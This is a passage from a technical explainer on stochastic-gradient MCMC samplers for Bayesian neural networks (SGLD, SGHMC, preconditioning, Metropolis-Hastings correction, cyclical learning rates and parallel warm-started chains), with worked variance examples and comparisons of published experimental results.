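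With many weights, the noise has a different strength in each direction. Mandt and colleagues derived the stationary equation for SGLD at a constant learning rate and found that SGLD overestimates the posterior covariance. The equation is linear, so at small learning rates the SGLD covariance is the posterior covariance plus the covariance of ordinary SGD at the same rate. In the earlier example, with A = 2, C = 4, 50,000 training examples and batches of 100, the posterior variance was 10⁻⁵. At an ordinary rate of 0.1, the variance is 1.11 × 10⁻³ for SGD and 1.12 × 10⁻³ for SGLD, so the added noise makes almost no difference. To get within 10% of the posterior variance, SGLD needs a rate of about 0.0001.

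More data makes this worse if the rate in ordinary units stays the same, because the posterior narrows as examples accumulate but the SGD part of the variance does not. In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) proved this for models whose energy is a single convex bowl. With α proportional to 1/N, the usual choice, the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD approach each other as N grows. In a one-dimensional linear regression, the distance between SGLD's distribution and the posterior does not shrink to zero.

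### Lowering the learning rate over time

Each SGLD step adds gradient noise with variance α²v and artificial noise with variance 2α. Their ratio is αv/2, which goes to zero as α does. Welling and Teh therefore lower the rate according to

αₖ = a(b + k)^(−γ), with γ above 0.5 and at most 1,

where k counts the steps and a and b are constants. The rates must have an infinite sum, so that the chain can reach any region however far away it starts. Their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the total variance that gradient noise contributes.

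SGLD behaves like ordinary training early in the run, when gradient noise dominates, and like Langevin dynamics later, when the artificial noise dominates. Welling and Teh suggest collecting samples only after αv/2, measured in the direction with the most gradient noise, is well below 1. In one experiment they used a threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to α = 0.01 and a variance of 1.11 in the one-weight example.

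They tested the schedule on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks, using one data point per step. The samples matched the true posterior closely after 10,000 passes through the data, or a million steps.

As the learning rate falls, the chain moves less per step and needs more steps to produce each independent sample. With γ = 0.55, running 100 times as many steps lowers the rate by a factor of about 13, so each independent sample takes about 13 times as many steps. Welling and Teh partly compensate by weighting each sample by its learning rate, since a simple average would give too much influence to the closely spaced samples at the end. Even so, Brosse and colleagues cite a result that the error after k steps shrinks at best in proportion to k^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many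 for independent samples. Most applications instead use a small constant rate and accept the bias.

### Momentum and friction

SGLD moves in a random walk, which covers distance slowly because successive steps often cancel out. HMC avoids this by giving the weights momentum, so that they keep moving in one direction for many steps. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) compares HMC to a hockey puck sliding over ice whose height at each point is U(θ). Replacing the exact gradient with a minibatch gradient is like adding a random wind, which keeps putting energy into the puck. The paper proves that with this noise the posterior is no longer the stationary distribution, even with infinitely small steps.

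Friction fixes this by removing energy at the rate the noise supplies it. The resulting sampler, SGHMC, updates a velocity u and then the weights:

u ← (1 − η)u − α ∇Ũ(θ) + √(2(η − γ̂)α) z

θ ← θ + u.

Here η is the friction and γ̂ = αv̂/2 estimates how much noise the minibatch already contributes, where v̂ is the estimated gradient variance. Without the noise term, the update is SGD with a momentum coefficient of 1 − η, so users can start from familiar settings. With the noise term, setting η = 1 and γ̂ = 0 gives exactly SGLD. The simplest choice is γ̂ = 0, which is justified for small learning rates because the minibatch contribution vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero.

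The one-weight example can also be solved for SGHMC. With γ̂ = 0, the stationary variance is

s = (2 − η)(2η + αv) / (η(4 − 2η − α)).

The table compares the two samplers, with a friction of 0.1 for SGHMC. The correct variance is 1.

| Sampler | α | Steps per independent sample | Variance, v = 0 | Variance, v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 0.1 | 19 | 1.053 | 2.11 |
| SGHMC | 0.01 | 20 | 1.003 | 2.01 |
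| SGLD | 0.01 | 199 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| SGHMC | 0.001 | 200 | 1.000 | 1.10 |

At equal speed, momentum removes nearly all the error from finite steps but hardly any of the error from gradient noise. Reducing the added noise by an accurate γ̂ would remove the gradient-noise error too. In the second row, the gradient noise already supplies exactly the variance the friction requires, so the correct amount of added noise is zero. But for a large network, v is a covariance matrix that changes with the weights, and practical estimates keep only its diagonal.

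Momentum helps more when the posterior is much narrower in some directions than in others. Chen and colleagues sampled a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 and found that SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD and that its samples were less correlated with each other. In a small network on MNIST, SGHMC's test error also fell much faster than SGLD's. On a million film ratings, the two had almost the same prediction error (0.8411 for SGHMC and 0.8412 for SGLD), and both did better than SGD (0.8538).

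Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured the bias on three ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, adding four kinds of artificial gradient noise. They scored each sampler by the squared error in its average of θ², divided by the variance of θ². When the noise varied with position, SGLD scored 0.33, 0.08 and 0.24 on the three distributions, and SGHMC scored 0.33, 0.10 and 0.22. A full-gradient sampler scored 0.004 or less on each. As in the one-weight example, momentum did not remove the bias caused by gradient noise.

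### Preconditioning

A single learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest direction of the posterior, which makes movement along flat directions very slow. Preconditioning gives each direction its own rate. With a positive definite matrix G, the SGLD update becomes

θ ← θ − α G ∇Ũ(θ) + √(2α) G^½ z.

G scales both the gradient and the noise, so a constant G keeps the posterior stationary in the limit of small steps. If G depends on the weights, the update needs an extra term to account for how G changes with them.

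Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, take G from the optimizer RMSprop. This G is a diagonal matrix that divides each weight's rate by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. They leave out the extra term to save computation, and show that this adds an error proportional to (1 − a)²/a³, where a is the decay rate of the running average. At their default of a = 0.99, the error is about 10⁻⁴ times an unknown constant.

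On a logistic regression with 690 examples, they compared the samples with a million HMC draws and found that preconditioning reduced the error in the estimated weights. For neural networks they measured only test error. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 1.24% with preconditioned SGLD, 1.40% with SGLD, 1.39% with RMSprop and 1.47% with SGD. Preconditioned SGLD therefore misclassified 16 fewer of the 10,000 test images than plain SGLD, which did no better than RMSprop.

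Another choice, stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, sets G from the inverse of the gradient noise covariance, like the matrix H that corrects the shape of SGD's scatter. In theory, it too samples the exact posterior at a fixed learning rate. In the regressions of Mandt and colleagues, the full matrix gave KL divergences of 0.8 on wine, 1.3 on protein and 0.005 on skin, better than SGLD's 2.9, 4.5 and 0.905. The diagonal version, the only one feasible for large networks, gave 12.8, 597.4 and 0.864. The comparison isn't entirely even, because SGLD ran at the largest stable learning rate and Fisher scoring at the rate from the matching formula. Still, as with plain SGD, a diagonal matrix left most of the mismatch. Nevertheless, according to Sommer and colleagues, the standard baseline in recent work is a version of SGHMC with RMSprop-like scaling.

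### The Metropolis-Hastings correction

Classical samplers remove the bias of finite steps by sometimes refusing to move. The Metropolis-Hastings correction treats each update as a proposal to go from θ to θ′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(θ′ | D) q(θ′ → θ)] / [p(θ | D) q(θ → θ′)]),

where q is the probability density of proposing that move. If the proposal fails, the chain stays at θ and counts it again. This makes the posterior exactly stationary at any learning rate, but every decision requires the likelihood of the whole dataset.

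Welling and Teh drop the correction because the rejection rate goes to zero along with the learning rate. In their test on brain recordings with 17,730 time points, SGLD drew 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, while a corrected sampler with full gradients drew 100,000 in 9,000 seconds, about 56 times as long per sample. The two gave very similar estimates of how uncertain each component was.

Sommer and Rügamer add that the number of weights matters, because the acceptance rule depends on the energy error summed over all of them. If each of 11.2 million weights contributes an error of one millionth, the total is 11.2, and the chain accepts about one proposal in 70,000. They also argue that a poor starting point and too few samples usually cause larger errors than finite step sizes do.

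This argument is weaker for minibatch samplers than for full-gradient ones. In the one-weight example with α = 0.1, finite steps raised the variance by 5%, but gradient noise more than doubled it. Drawing more samples reduces random error but not bias. The 2019 review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* therefore notes that larger computing budgets favor exact methods.

Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin (2021), in *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients*, object that users cannot monitor the error without an acceptance probability. They prove that for standard SGHMC this probability is always zero. An SGHMC step moves the weights by exactly the new velocity, θ′ = θ + u′. The reversed step starts at θ′ and moves by −u, the negative of the old velocity, so it returns to θ only if u = u′. This has probability zero because the update adds random noise to the velocity.

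Their remedy is an older integrator with symmetric steps. Each step partly refreshes the momentum with noise, takes half a gradient step, moves the weights, takes another half gradient step, and refreshes the momentum again. The acceptance probability is positive and depends only on the change in total energy during the middle three operations. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it was close to 1 only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, far below the usual rates. Because acceptance also depends on dimension, low acceptance at higher rates does not prove that the predictions there are wrong. Sommer and Rügamer cite the paper to support their view that strict correction isn't essential, but it ends with a call for researchers to demand correct samplers.

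A compromise is to correct rarely. Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin describe running ten epochs on minibatches, then spending one epoch on a single decision to accept or reject the result. The correction adds about 10% to the computation, but a rejection discards all ten epochs. *AMAGOLD* (2020) uses the same idea, with a proof that it converges to the exact target distribution. Chen and colleagues had warned that long runs between corrections lead to very low acceptance rates, because noisy gradients make the energy drift further. The learning rate also can't simply decrease between corrections, because the reversed path would have to use the same rates in the opposite order.

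### At most one useful sample per pass

Mandt and colleagues claim that no minibatch sampler can produce more than one independent posterior sample per pass through the dataset. This claim depends on their four assumptions about SGD and on a fifth, that the data come from the model itself and are plentiful enough for the posterior to be Gaussian and for C to equal A.

Under these assumptions, the posterior covariance is A⁻¹/N, and a sampler that relies on stochastic gradients must process at least N examples per independent sample. If it needed only m examples, with m smaller than N, the average of M samples would estimate the minimum with covariance A⁻¹/(NM) after processing mM examples. Averaging the weights of an SGD run over the same mM examples gives a larger covariance, A⁻¹/(mM), but no method that relies on stochastic gradients can be more precise than averaged SGD.

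Two other calculations give the same scale. Welling and Teh estimated that SGLD, once it is sampling properly, needs about N/n steps to cross the posterior, which is one pass through the data. Brosse and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch enough to fix SGLD's bias makes the computation proportional to N.

Mandt and colleagues exempt methods that use more information about the source of the gradient noise. Brosse and colleagues analyze one such method, which subtracts from each example's gradient that example's gradient at a fixed reference point near the minimum. This cancels most of the noise close to that point. After a single preparation stage whose computation grows with N, the computation per sample does not depend on N. The proof requires a convex energy with one minimum, whereas a chain in a neural network can move far from any reference point.

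One sample per pass is an optimistic limit for real networks. In a direction that the data do not constrain, the posterior is as wide as the prior, with a variance of 1/5. At an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, with 50,000 images and batches of 100, SGLD adds a variance of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so it needs about 50,000 steps, or 100 epochs, to reach the prior's variance. At the rate of 0.0001 that kept the bias to 10% in the earlier example, it needs about 100,000 epochs. The delay does little harm if predictions barely change along such directions.

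### Differences from SWAG

SWAG relies only on minibatch noise, while SGLD and SGHMC add noise of known size to every weight, so they also move in the many directions without gradient noise. If the learning rate is too high, gradient noise still dominates in the sharp directions, and the samples there resemble those of SGD.

Another difference is that SWAG's Gaussian can generate any number of new networks, whereas an SG-MCMC run has no formula for its distribution and produces only the snapshots it saved. Getting more samples requires running the chain again. But because the chain visited each saved network, the samples can follow a curved valley in the loss that a Gaussian would cut across.

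For a ResNet-18, 30 snapshots take up about 1.35 gigabytes, compared with about 1 gigabyte for a SWAG Gaussian with K = 20. Li and colleagues stored fewer snapshots by keeping one in every 100 steps, which loses little because neighboring snapshots are similar. They also trained a single network to imitate the averaged predictions. On the larger MNIST network, its error was 1.41%, compared with 1.24% for the full average, so it lost all of the improvement over plain SGLD.

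## How a cyclical learning rate collects several models in one run

At a learning rate small enough for accurate sampling, an SGLD or SGHMC chain can spend its whole run in one basin. A larger rate moves the chain between basins but makes its samples less accurate. In *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly raise the learning rate abruptly and then lower it almost to zero within a single run. They save networks only near the end of each decrease.

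### Exploration without noise, sampling with noise

Take a run of K steps divided into M equal cycles, and let r be the completed fraction of the current cycle. The learning rate is

α = (α₀/2) [cos(πr) + 1].

Each cycle starts at a learning rate of α₀, falls to α₀/2 at its midpoint and ends near zero. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed this schedule for ordinary training in 2016.

While r is below a threshold β, the exploration share, the weights follow ordinary SGD,

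θ ← θ − α ∇Ũ(θ),

and the run saves nothing. This stage moves the weights out of the previous region and into a new one with low loss. It adds no noise, and Zhang and colleagues found that noise early in training hurt convergence in ordinary SG-MCMC. Once r reaches β, the update becomes SGLD or SGHMC, and the run saves networks until the cycle ends. Networks saved earlier would be poor samples, because the learning rate is still too high.

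For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, in four cycles of 50 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.5. They chose a different share of each cycle to spend on exploration for each dataset. With a share of 0.8, sampling starts at a learning rate of 0.25 × (cos(0.8π) + 1) = 0.048.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration share β | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Epochs of exploration per cycle | 40 | 47 |
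| Epochs of sampling per cycle | 10 | 3 |
| Learning rate when sampling starts | 0.048 | 0.0044 |
| Sampling's share of the sum of the cycle's learning rates | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Networks saved per cycle | 3 | 3 |

The sum of the learning rates limits how far the added noise can move the weights. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, one CIFAR-10 sampling stage of SGLD adds a variance of about 0.003 to a weight that the data do not constrain, compared with a variance of 0.2 for the prior that Izmailov and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 runs also divided the noise variance by about 220 (a temperature of 0.0045). The three networks from one cycle therefore have similar weights, and nearly all the movement between cycles comes from the noise-free stage.

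The rate is also too high for accurate sampling during most of the sampling stage. In the earlier one-weight example, SGLD needed a rate of about 0.0001 to come within 10% of the posterior variance. This schedule falls below that rate only in the last half epoch of each cycle.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a cycle long enough for ordinary SGD to get close to a solution. On CIFAR-10, for example, SGD reaches an error of about 5% after 50 epochs. They tune the exploration share β by cross-validation. Neither setting affected the results much. With two to five cycles and β from 0.7 to 0.9, the CIFAR-10 error of cyclical SGLD stayed between 4.08% and 4.34%.

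### Weighting the cycles

If each cycle samples its own region Θₘ of the weights, the Bayesian prediction should weight that region by its posterior probability wₘ. Zhang and colleagues estimate wₘ from the Kₘ networks of the cycle with a harmonic mean of their likelihoods:

ŵₘ = [ (1/Kₘ) Σⱼ 1/p(D | θⱼ) ]⁻¹.

This formula leaves out the size of the region. Inside Θₘ, the posterior samples have density p(D | θ) p(θ) / (p(D) wₘ), so the average of 1/p(D | θ) over them converges to P(Θₘ) / (p(D) wₘ), where P(Θₘ) is the prior probability of the region. The inverse of this limit is the average likelihood in the region, which is proportional to wₘ/P(Θₘ) rather than to the region's total probability wₘ. A wide basin and a narrow one with the same likelihood would get the same weight, although the wide one holds more of the posterior.

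In the neural network experiments, Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting every network equally because their likelihoods were similarly high. But the likelihood is a product over 50,000 images, so even a tiny difference in average training loss makes the likelihoods very unequal. With equal weights, each basin counts in proportion to how often training lands in it, as in a deep ensemble.

### What the convergence theorems cover

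Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about cyclical SGLD. One concerns the average of some smooth function of the weights, such as a predicted probability, over all K steps of the run. The proof starts from a known bound for SG-MCMC, in which the bias is at most of the order of (1 + Σα²)/Σα. For the cosine schedule the rates add up to α₀K/2 and their squares to 3α₀²K/8, so the bound becomes

2/(α₀K) + 3α₀/4,

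up to constant factors. A longer run shrinks the term 2/(α₀K) but not 3α₀/4, so a run with a fixed starting rate stays biased however long it lasts. The decreasing schedule of Welling and Teh avoids this because its squared rates have a finite sum.

A user who knows the length of the run, K, can lower α₀ to match. The bound on the mean squared error is of order 1/(α₀K) + α₀², which is smallest when α₀ is proportional to K^(−1/3). The typical error then shrinks as K^(−1/3), no faster than the best rate for a decreasing schedule. The number of cycles M cancels out of both sums, so the bound does not depend on it, and the theorem shows no benefit from restarting the learning rate.

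The other theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance between the chain's distribution after K steps and the posterior. This distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Part of the bound decays exponentially as α₀K grows, but another part, which comes from the finite step size and gradient noise, grows with α₀K. If the gradient noise stays at a fixed level, no choice of α₀ makes both parts vanish, so the theorem doesn't prove that the distance goes to zero.

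Both proofs assume noise at every step and leave out the exploration stage, which makes up 80% or 94% of the CIFAR runs. That stage determines which basins the run reaches, and the theorems don't constrain how the probability of reaching a basin relates to its posterior probability.

### A test on 25 Gaussians

Zhang and colleagues tested the schedule on a two-dimensional distribution with 25 equal Gaussian peaks on a grid. Neighboring centers are 2 units apart, and each peak has a variance of 0.03. Halfway between two neighboring centers, the density is about nine million times lower than at a center, so a chain with small steps almost never crosses between peaks.

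In the published plot, four SGLD chains of 50,000 steps found 4 of the 25 peaks, while four cyclical chains found all 25. The cyclical chains had 30 cycles, a starting rate of 0.09 and an exploration share of one quarter. They can leave a peak because their large steps are unstable. Near a peak's center, each noise-free step multiplies the distance to the center by 1 − α/0.03, where α is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.09 this factor is −2, so the chain lands on the other side of the center, twice as far away, and soon leaves the peak. It can settle only after the rate falls below 0.06, about 40% of the way through the cycle.

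The averages over ten runs in the paper's appendix are less clear-cut. There, a peak counts as covered if more than 100 samples lie within 0.25 of its center.

| Sampler | One chain | Parallel chains |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 1.8 | 18 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 6.7 | 24.4 |

The two SGLD figures cannot both describe runs like those in the plot, because four chains that cover 1.8 peaks each can cover at most 7.2 in total. The figure for one cyclical chain is also low. If each of its 30 cycles ended in a random peak, the chain would cover about 18 on average, so the cycles must often return to the same peaks.

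The comparison does not isolate the effect of restarting. The ordinary SGLD chain used a rate of 0.05 k^(−0.55) at step k, and its rates add up to about 14 over the run, compared with 2,250 for the cyclical chain. A chain with a large constant rate would also have moved much further than the SGLD baseline. A test on three logistic regressions, whose posteriors have a single peak, has the same problem because the ordinary chains again had a much lower average rate. On a credit dataset with 690 examples, 5,000 samples from cyclical SGHMC were equivalent to 4,707 independent ones, compared with 1,317 for ordinary SGHMC.

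### Snapshot ensembles

Snapshot ensembles use the same cosine cycles without added noise. Huang, Li and colleagues (*Snapshot Ensembles*, 2017) divided the usual number of training epochs into several cycles, saved one network at the end of each, and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. They compared this with two controls that use the same total number of epochs. One saves equally spaced snapshots from a run with an ordinary schedule. The other starts every cycle from new random weights, which gives a small deep ensemble of briefly trained networks. The table gives the percentage error on CIFAR-100.

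| Method | ResNet-110 | DenseNet-40 | DenseNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 28.02 | 24.42 | 19.25 |
| Snapshots from an ordinary schedule | 26.97 | 24.63 | 19.30 |
| New random weights each cycle | 24.54 | 22.51 | 18.38 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 24.19 | 21.93 | 17.41 |

Snapshots from an ordinary schedule helped little or not at all, so the gain comes from the cycles rather than from averaging alone. Continuing from the previous cycle's weights worked better than starting again, especially for the largest network, which learns too little from scratch in 50 epochs. With a larger training budget, separately started networks do better. A snapshot ensemble performed about as well as two fully trained independent networks and took only as much training as one.

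Cycles that are too short hurt accuracy. On ImageNet with 90 epochs, Huang and colleagues lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.01% to 23.33% with two cycles, but only to 23.96% with three. On CIFAR-100 with 300 epochs, four to eight cycles all gave nearly the same error.

### The gain from cycling and the gain from sampling

Snapshot ensembles differ from cyclical SG-MCMC only in lacking the sampling stage, so comparing the two separates the improvement due to sampling from the improvement due to the rest of the method. Zhang and colleagues ran all the methods for 200 epochs on a ResNet-18 and averaged the test errors over three runs. They left the noise out of ordinary SGHMC for the first 150 epochs to make it as strong as possible.

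| Test error (%) | CIFAR-10, no cycles | CIFAR-10, four cycles | CIFAR-100, no cycles | CIFAR-100, four cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 5.17 | 4.39 | 22.98 | 20.81 |
| SGHMC | 4.93 | 4.27 | 22.60 | 20.50 |

On CIFAR-100, cycling the learning rate lowers the error by 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points, with or without sampling noise. Adding the noise lowers it by 0.3 to 0.4 points, with or without cycling. Cycling therefore accounts for more than 85% of the drop from SGD with momentum to cyclical SGHMC. The rest of the drop, from 20.81% with Snapshot ensembles to 20.50% with cyclical SGHMC, is about twice its standard error. On CIFAR-10, cycling lowers the error by 0.7 to 0.8 points and the noise lowers it by 0.1 to 0.2.

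Part of that gain could come from averaging more networks rather than from noise, since cyclical SGHMC averaged twelve and the snapshot ensemble averaged four. A fairer control would save three networks per cycle without noise. Zhang and colleagues did run cyclical SGLD at several noise levels, including zero, and the best result on each dataset came with some noise.

On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs, with three cycles and three saved networks per cycle.

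| Method | Log loss | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.9595 | 76.05 |
| SGHMC | 0.9308 | 76.27 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.8941 | 77.14 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 0.8882 | 77.11 |

The snapshot ensemble correctly classified about 14 more of the 50,000 test images than the sampler did, a negligible difference. The sampler had the lower log loss, but more than 90% of the improvement over SGD with momentum was achieved without sampling.

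Zhang and colleagues also compared one cyclical run with several separate chains. A single cyclical SGHMC chain of 200 epochs had an error of 20.50% on CIFAR-100, while four ordinary chains of 100 epochs each had 20.82%, despite using twice as many epochs in total. Four ordinary chains of 200 epochs each reached 19.72%, and four cyclical chains of that length reached 19.19%. A single cyclical run is therefore useful when training time is limited, but several full-length runs give lower error.

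### Separate basins and different functions

Zhang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the cycles reach different modes. First, they projected the twelve CIFAR-100 networks onto a plane, preserving the distances between weight vectors as well as possible. The networks formed four clusters, one per cycle, while those from ordinary SG-MCMC formed one. The timing of the snapshots would produce such clusters in almost any case. Each cycle's three networks come from its last three epochs, at learning rates below 0.0044, and 47 epochs at rates of up to 0.5 separate one group from the next.

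They also measured the test error along the straight line in weight space between networks from consecutive cycles. The error spiked between these networks but not between networks from ordinary SG-MCMC. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of spike between most of their snapshots.

A spike in the loss along the straight line between two networks is only weak evidence that they compute different functions. In the earlier two-weight network w₁w₂x, the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function and lie in the same curved valley. But their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) outputs 1.56x instead of x, so the loss spikes between them. The loss can also spike between networks that differ only by swapped neurons.

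Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, looked for curves of low loss between snapshots. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with restarts after epochs 10, 30, 70 and 150. As in the other experiments, the training loss rose sharply along the straight lines from the epoch 30 and epoch 70 networks to the epoch 150 network. They then trained a path with one bend to minimize the average loss, and the loss stayed low along it. The networks did not appear to lie in different basins, and Gotmare and colleagues suggest that "escaping local minima" may oversimplify what restarts do. However, they found similar low-loss paths between networks trained with different optimizers, batch sizes and initializations, so a path between two snapshots does not show that restarts explore less than separate training does.

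Comparing the networks' predictions is a better test of whether they differ than comparing their weights. On CIFAR-100, a single network from cyclical SG-MCMC had a higher error than one from ordinary SG-MCMC, but averaging the cyclical networks' predictions gave a much lower error. This can happen only if the networks make mistakes on different images. Huang and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities of pairs of snapshots were less correlated in a cyclical run than among the late snapshots of an ordinary run.

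Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters, which belong to none of its classes. The cyclical samplers made the fewest confident predictions of the methods compared, which included Snapshot ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expect this result if sampling within a basin adds information about uncertainty, but they did not report accuracy for the same networks.

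### Cycling with many samples

In a controlled comparison, *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) found less diversity with a cosine cyclical learning rate than with a constant one. Both runs used SGHMC on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and no data augmentation. Each run had 100 cycles of 5,000 steps (about 31 epochs) each and saved one network per cycle. The paper measured diversity as ensemble ambiguity, the gap between the members' average loss and the loss of their combined prediction.

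| Schedule | Parameterization | Error (%) | Log loss | Ensemble ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Standard | 13.5 | 0.441 | 0.209 |
| Cyclical | Standard | 13.3 | 0.422 | 0.186 |
| Constant | Expanded | 11.5 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| Cyclical | Expanded | 12.1 | 0.388 | 0.242 |

With the standard network, cycling improved the log loss by 4% but reduced the ambiguity by 11%, probably because the low rate at the end of each cycle lets every network settle into a better solution, which helps the average even though the networks agree more. The constant-rate run also saved its networks 5,000 steps apart, so it had plenty of time to move between samples. The four-cycle experiment of Zhang and colleagues gave the ordinary sampler only 50 epochs to collect all its networks.

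Kim and colleagues propose an expanded parameterization as an improvement. During sampling they store each weight matrix W as a product PVQ of three matrices, and afterwards they multiply the three together, so prediction takes no extra computation. A gradient step on the factors changes W by the ordinary gradient multiplied by matrices built from P, V and Q. This enlarges the steps in some directions more than in others, like a preconditioner that the sampler learns as it runs. The expanded parameterization lowered the log loss by more than cycling did. Adding cycling to it made the error and log loss slightly worse. The expanded parameterization increased the time per cycle from 61 to 64 seconds.

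Kim and colleagues also measured the simulation error caused by a high starting rate, using the sampler of Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin, which has a positive acceptance probability. Higher peak rates gave more varied networks and better averaged predictions, but larger simulation errors. At a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which gave good predictions, the acceptance probability was only about 25%.

### Equal training or equal numbers of networks

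Cyclical SGLD did not always beat Snapshot ensembles in later tests. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, scored each method by the size of the deep ensemble that would match its log loss after temperature scaling. They tested several architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD scored below deep ensembles but above every other method, including SWAG, dropout, variational training and a Laplace approximation. On CIFAR, the scores of these two methods kept rising almost in proportion to the number of networks, while methods confined to one basin leveled off.

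In most of these tests, Snapshot ensembles did better than cyclical SGLD. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training budget. They compared the methods at equal numbers of networks, and because cyclical SGLD saves three networks per cycle where Snapshot saves one, Snapshot trained for three times as many cycles. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the number of cycles, so cyclical SGLD had three times as many networks. The two results are compatible because extra samples within a cycle help a little when the training budget is the limit, while extra cycles help more when the limit is the number of networks that can be run at prediction time.

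*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025) uses the cyclical schedule with SGHMC to sample networks that predict the forces between atoms. For a molecule on a surface, a model trained from scratch first needed 500,000 steps to converge, a pretrained one needed 100,000, and cycles of 50,000 steps then produced the remaining samples. Sommer and colleagues adjust the step size of their microcanonical sampler automatically, and note that the resulting schedule on average resembles the falling part of a cosine cycle.

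Sommer and Rügamer argue that methods that explore one region after another, including cyclical learning rates, become less efficient as the number of weights grows because successive samples are increasingly correlated. They prefer to explore in parallel, starting from several independently trained networks. Kim and colleagues also note that a cyclical chain usually needs many steps to move between modes and often fails to capture all of them.

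## Many short chains started from trained networks

A cyclical run visits basins one after another, but several research groups now sample different basins in parallel. They train networks from different random starts, as for a deep ensemble, and start a separate chain at each trained network. Each chain draws many samples near its starting point, and the model average pools the samples from all chains. Many papers call the result a Bayesian deep ensemble.

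### Parallel chains and what they cost

A sampler that starts from random weights needs a long burn-in to reach the region where the posterior has most of its mass, and an optimizer gets there much faster. If the chains start from different trained networks, no chain has to cross a region of high loss to reach another basin. The chains can run in parallel on separate devices, and samples from different chains are independent.

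The drawback is that short chains stay near their starting points, so each basin is still weighted by how often training lands there, as in a deep ensemble.

Sommer and Rügamer claim that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Measured times are mostly somewhat higher than they claim. Sommer and colleagues found that sampling took about 1.1 times as long as training for a ResNet-18 and 2.6 times as long for a small language model. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) trained each network for 20 epochs and sampled for 40. Including training, these runs took 2.1 to 3.6 times as much computation as a deep ensemble with the same number of members. A fair comparison would give the deep ensemble two to four times as many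 members.

Sommer and Rügamer make such a comparison on a small regression task, predicting airfoil noise with a network of about 700 weights. A deep ensemble needed 35 members to match one chain of 1,000 samples and took longer to run on the same ten processor cores. The larger experiments lack this control.

### Motion at constant energy

HMC and SGHMC give the weights a velocity that can grow or shrink. Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo fixes the total energy and keeps only the direction of motion, a vector u of length 1:

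dθ = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [ ∇log p(θ | D)/(d − 1) dt + η dW ],

where d is the number of weights and η controls how quickly the chain forgets its direction. The weights move at constant speed, and the gradient only turns them. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of each push that is parallel to u, which keeps the length of u at 1.

The factor 1/(d − 1) makes the posterior stationary. When many chains pass through a region in all directions, the gradient bends their paths toward higher posterior density, so they crowd together as they move uphill. With this factor, the density of chains grows along each path at exactly the same rate as the posterior density.

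Random noise in this process can only change the chain's direction. It adds no energy, so no friction is needed to remove any, and the posterior remains the stationary distribution however strong the noise is. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combined the sampler with warm-started parallel chains in a method called MILE. MILE computes every gradient on the full dataset. In the small regression experiments, each chain took 60,000 steps, 50,000 of them for tuning.

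### Minibatch noise in place of added noise

If the strength of the noise doesn't matter, the random error of a minibatch gradient might supply all the noise. Sommer and colleagues tested this by replacing the full gradient with a scaled minibatch gradient and dropping the noise term η dW. They call the resulting family of methods SMILE, for stochastic microcanonical Langevin ensembles.

They prove that in the limit of small steps the posterior remains stationary if the gradient noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. The proof fails for unequal noise. In a flat region of a posterior over two weights, for example, the noise might be ten times stronger along the first axis than along the second. Only noise perpendicular to the direction of motion affects the chain, so it tends to keep going when it moves along the first axis and soon turns when it moves along the second. It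 is then 100 times as likely to be moving along the first axis as along the second. The crowding argument requires all directions to be equally likely at each point, so the chain samples the wrong distribution when the posterior is not flat.

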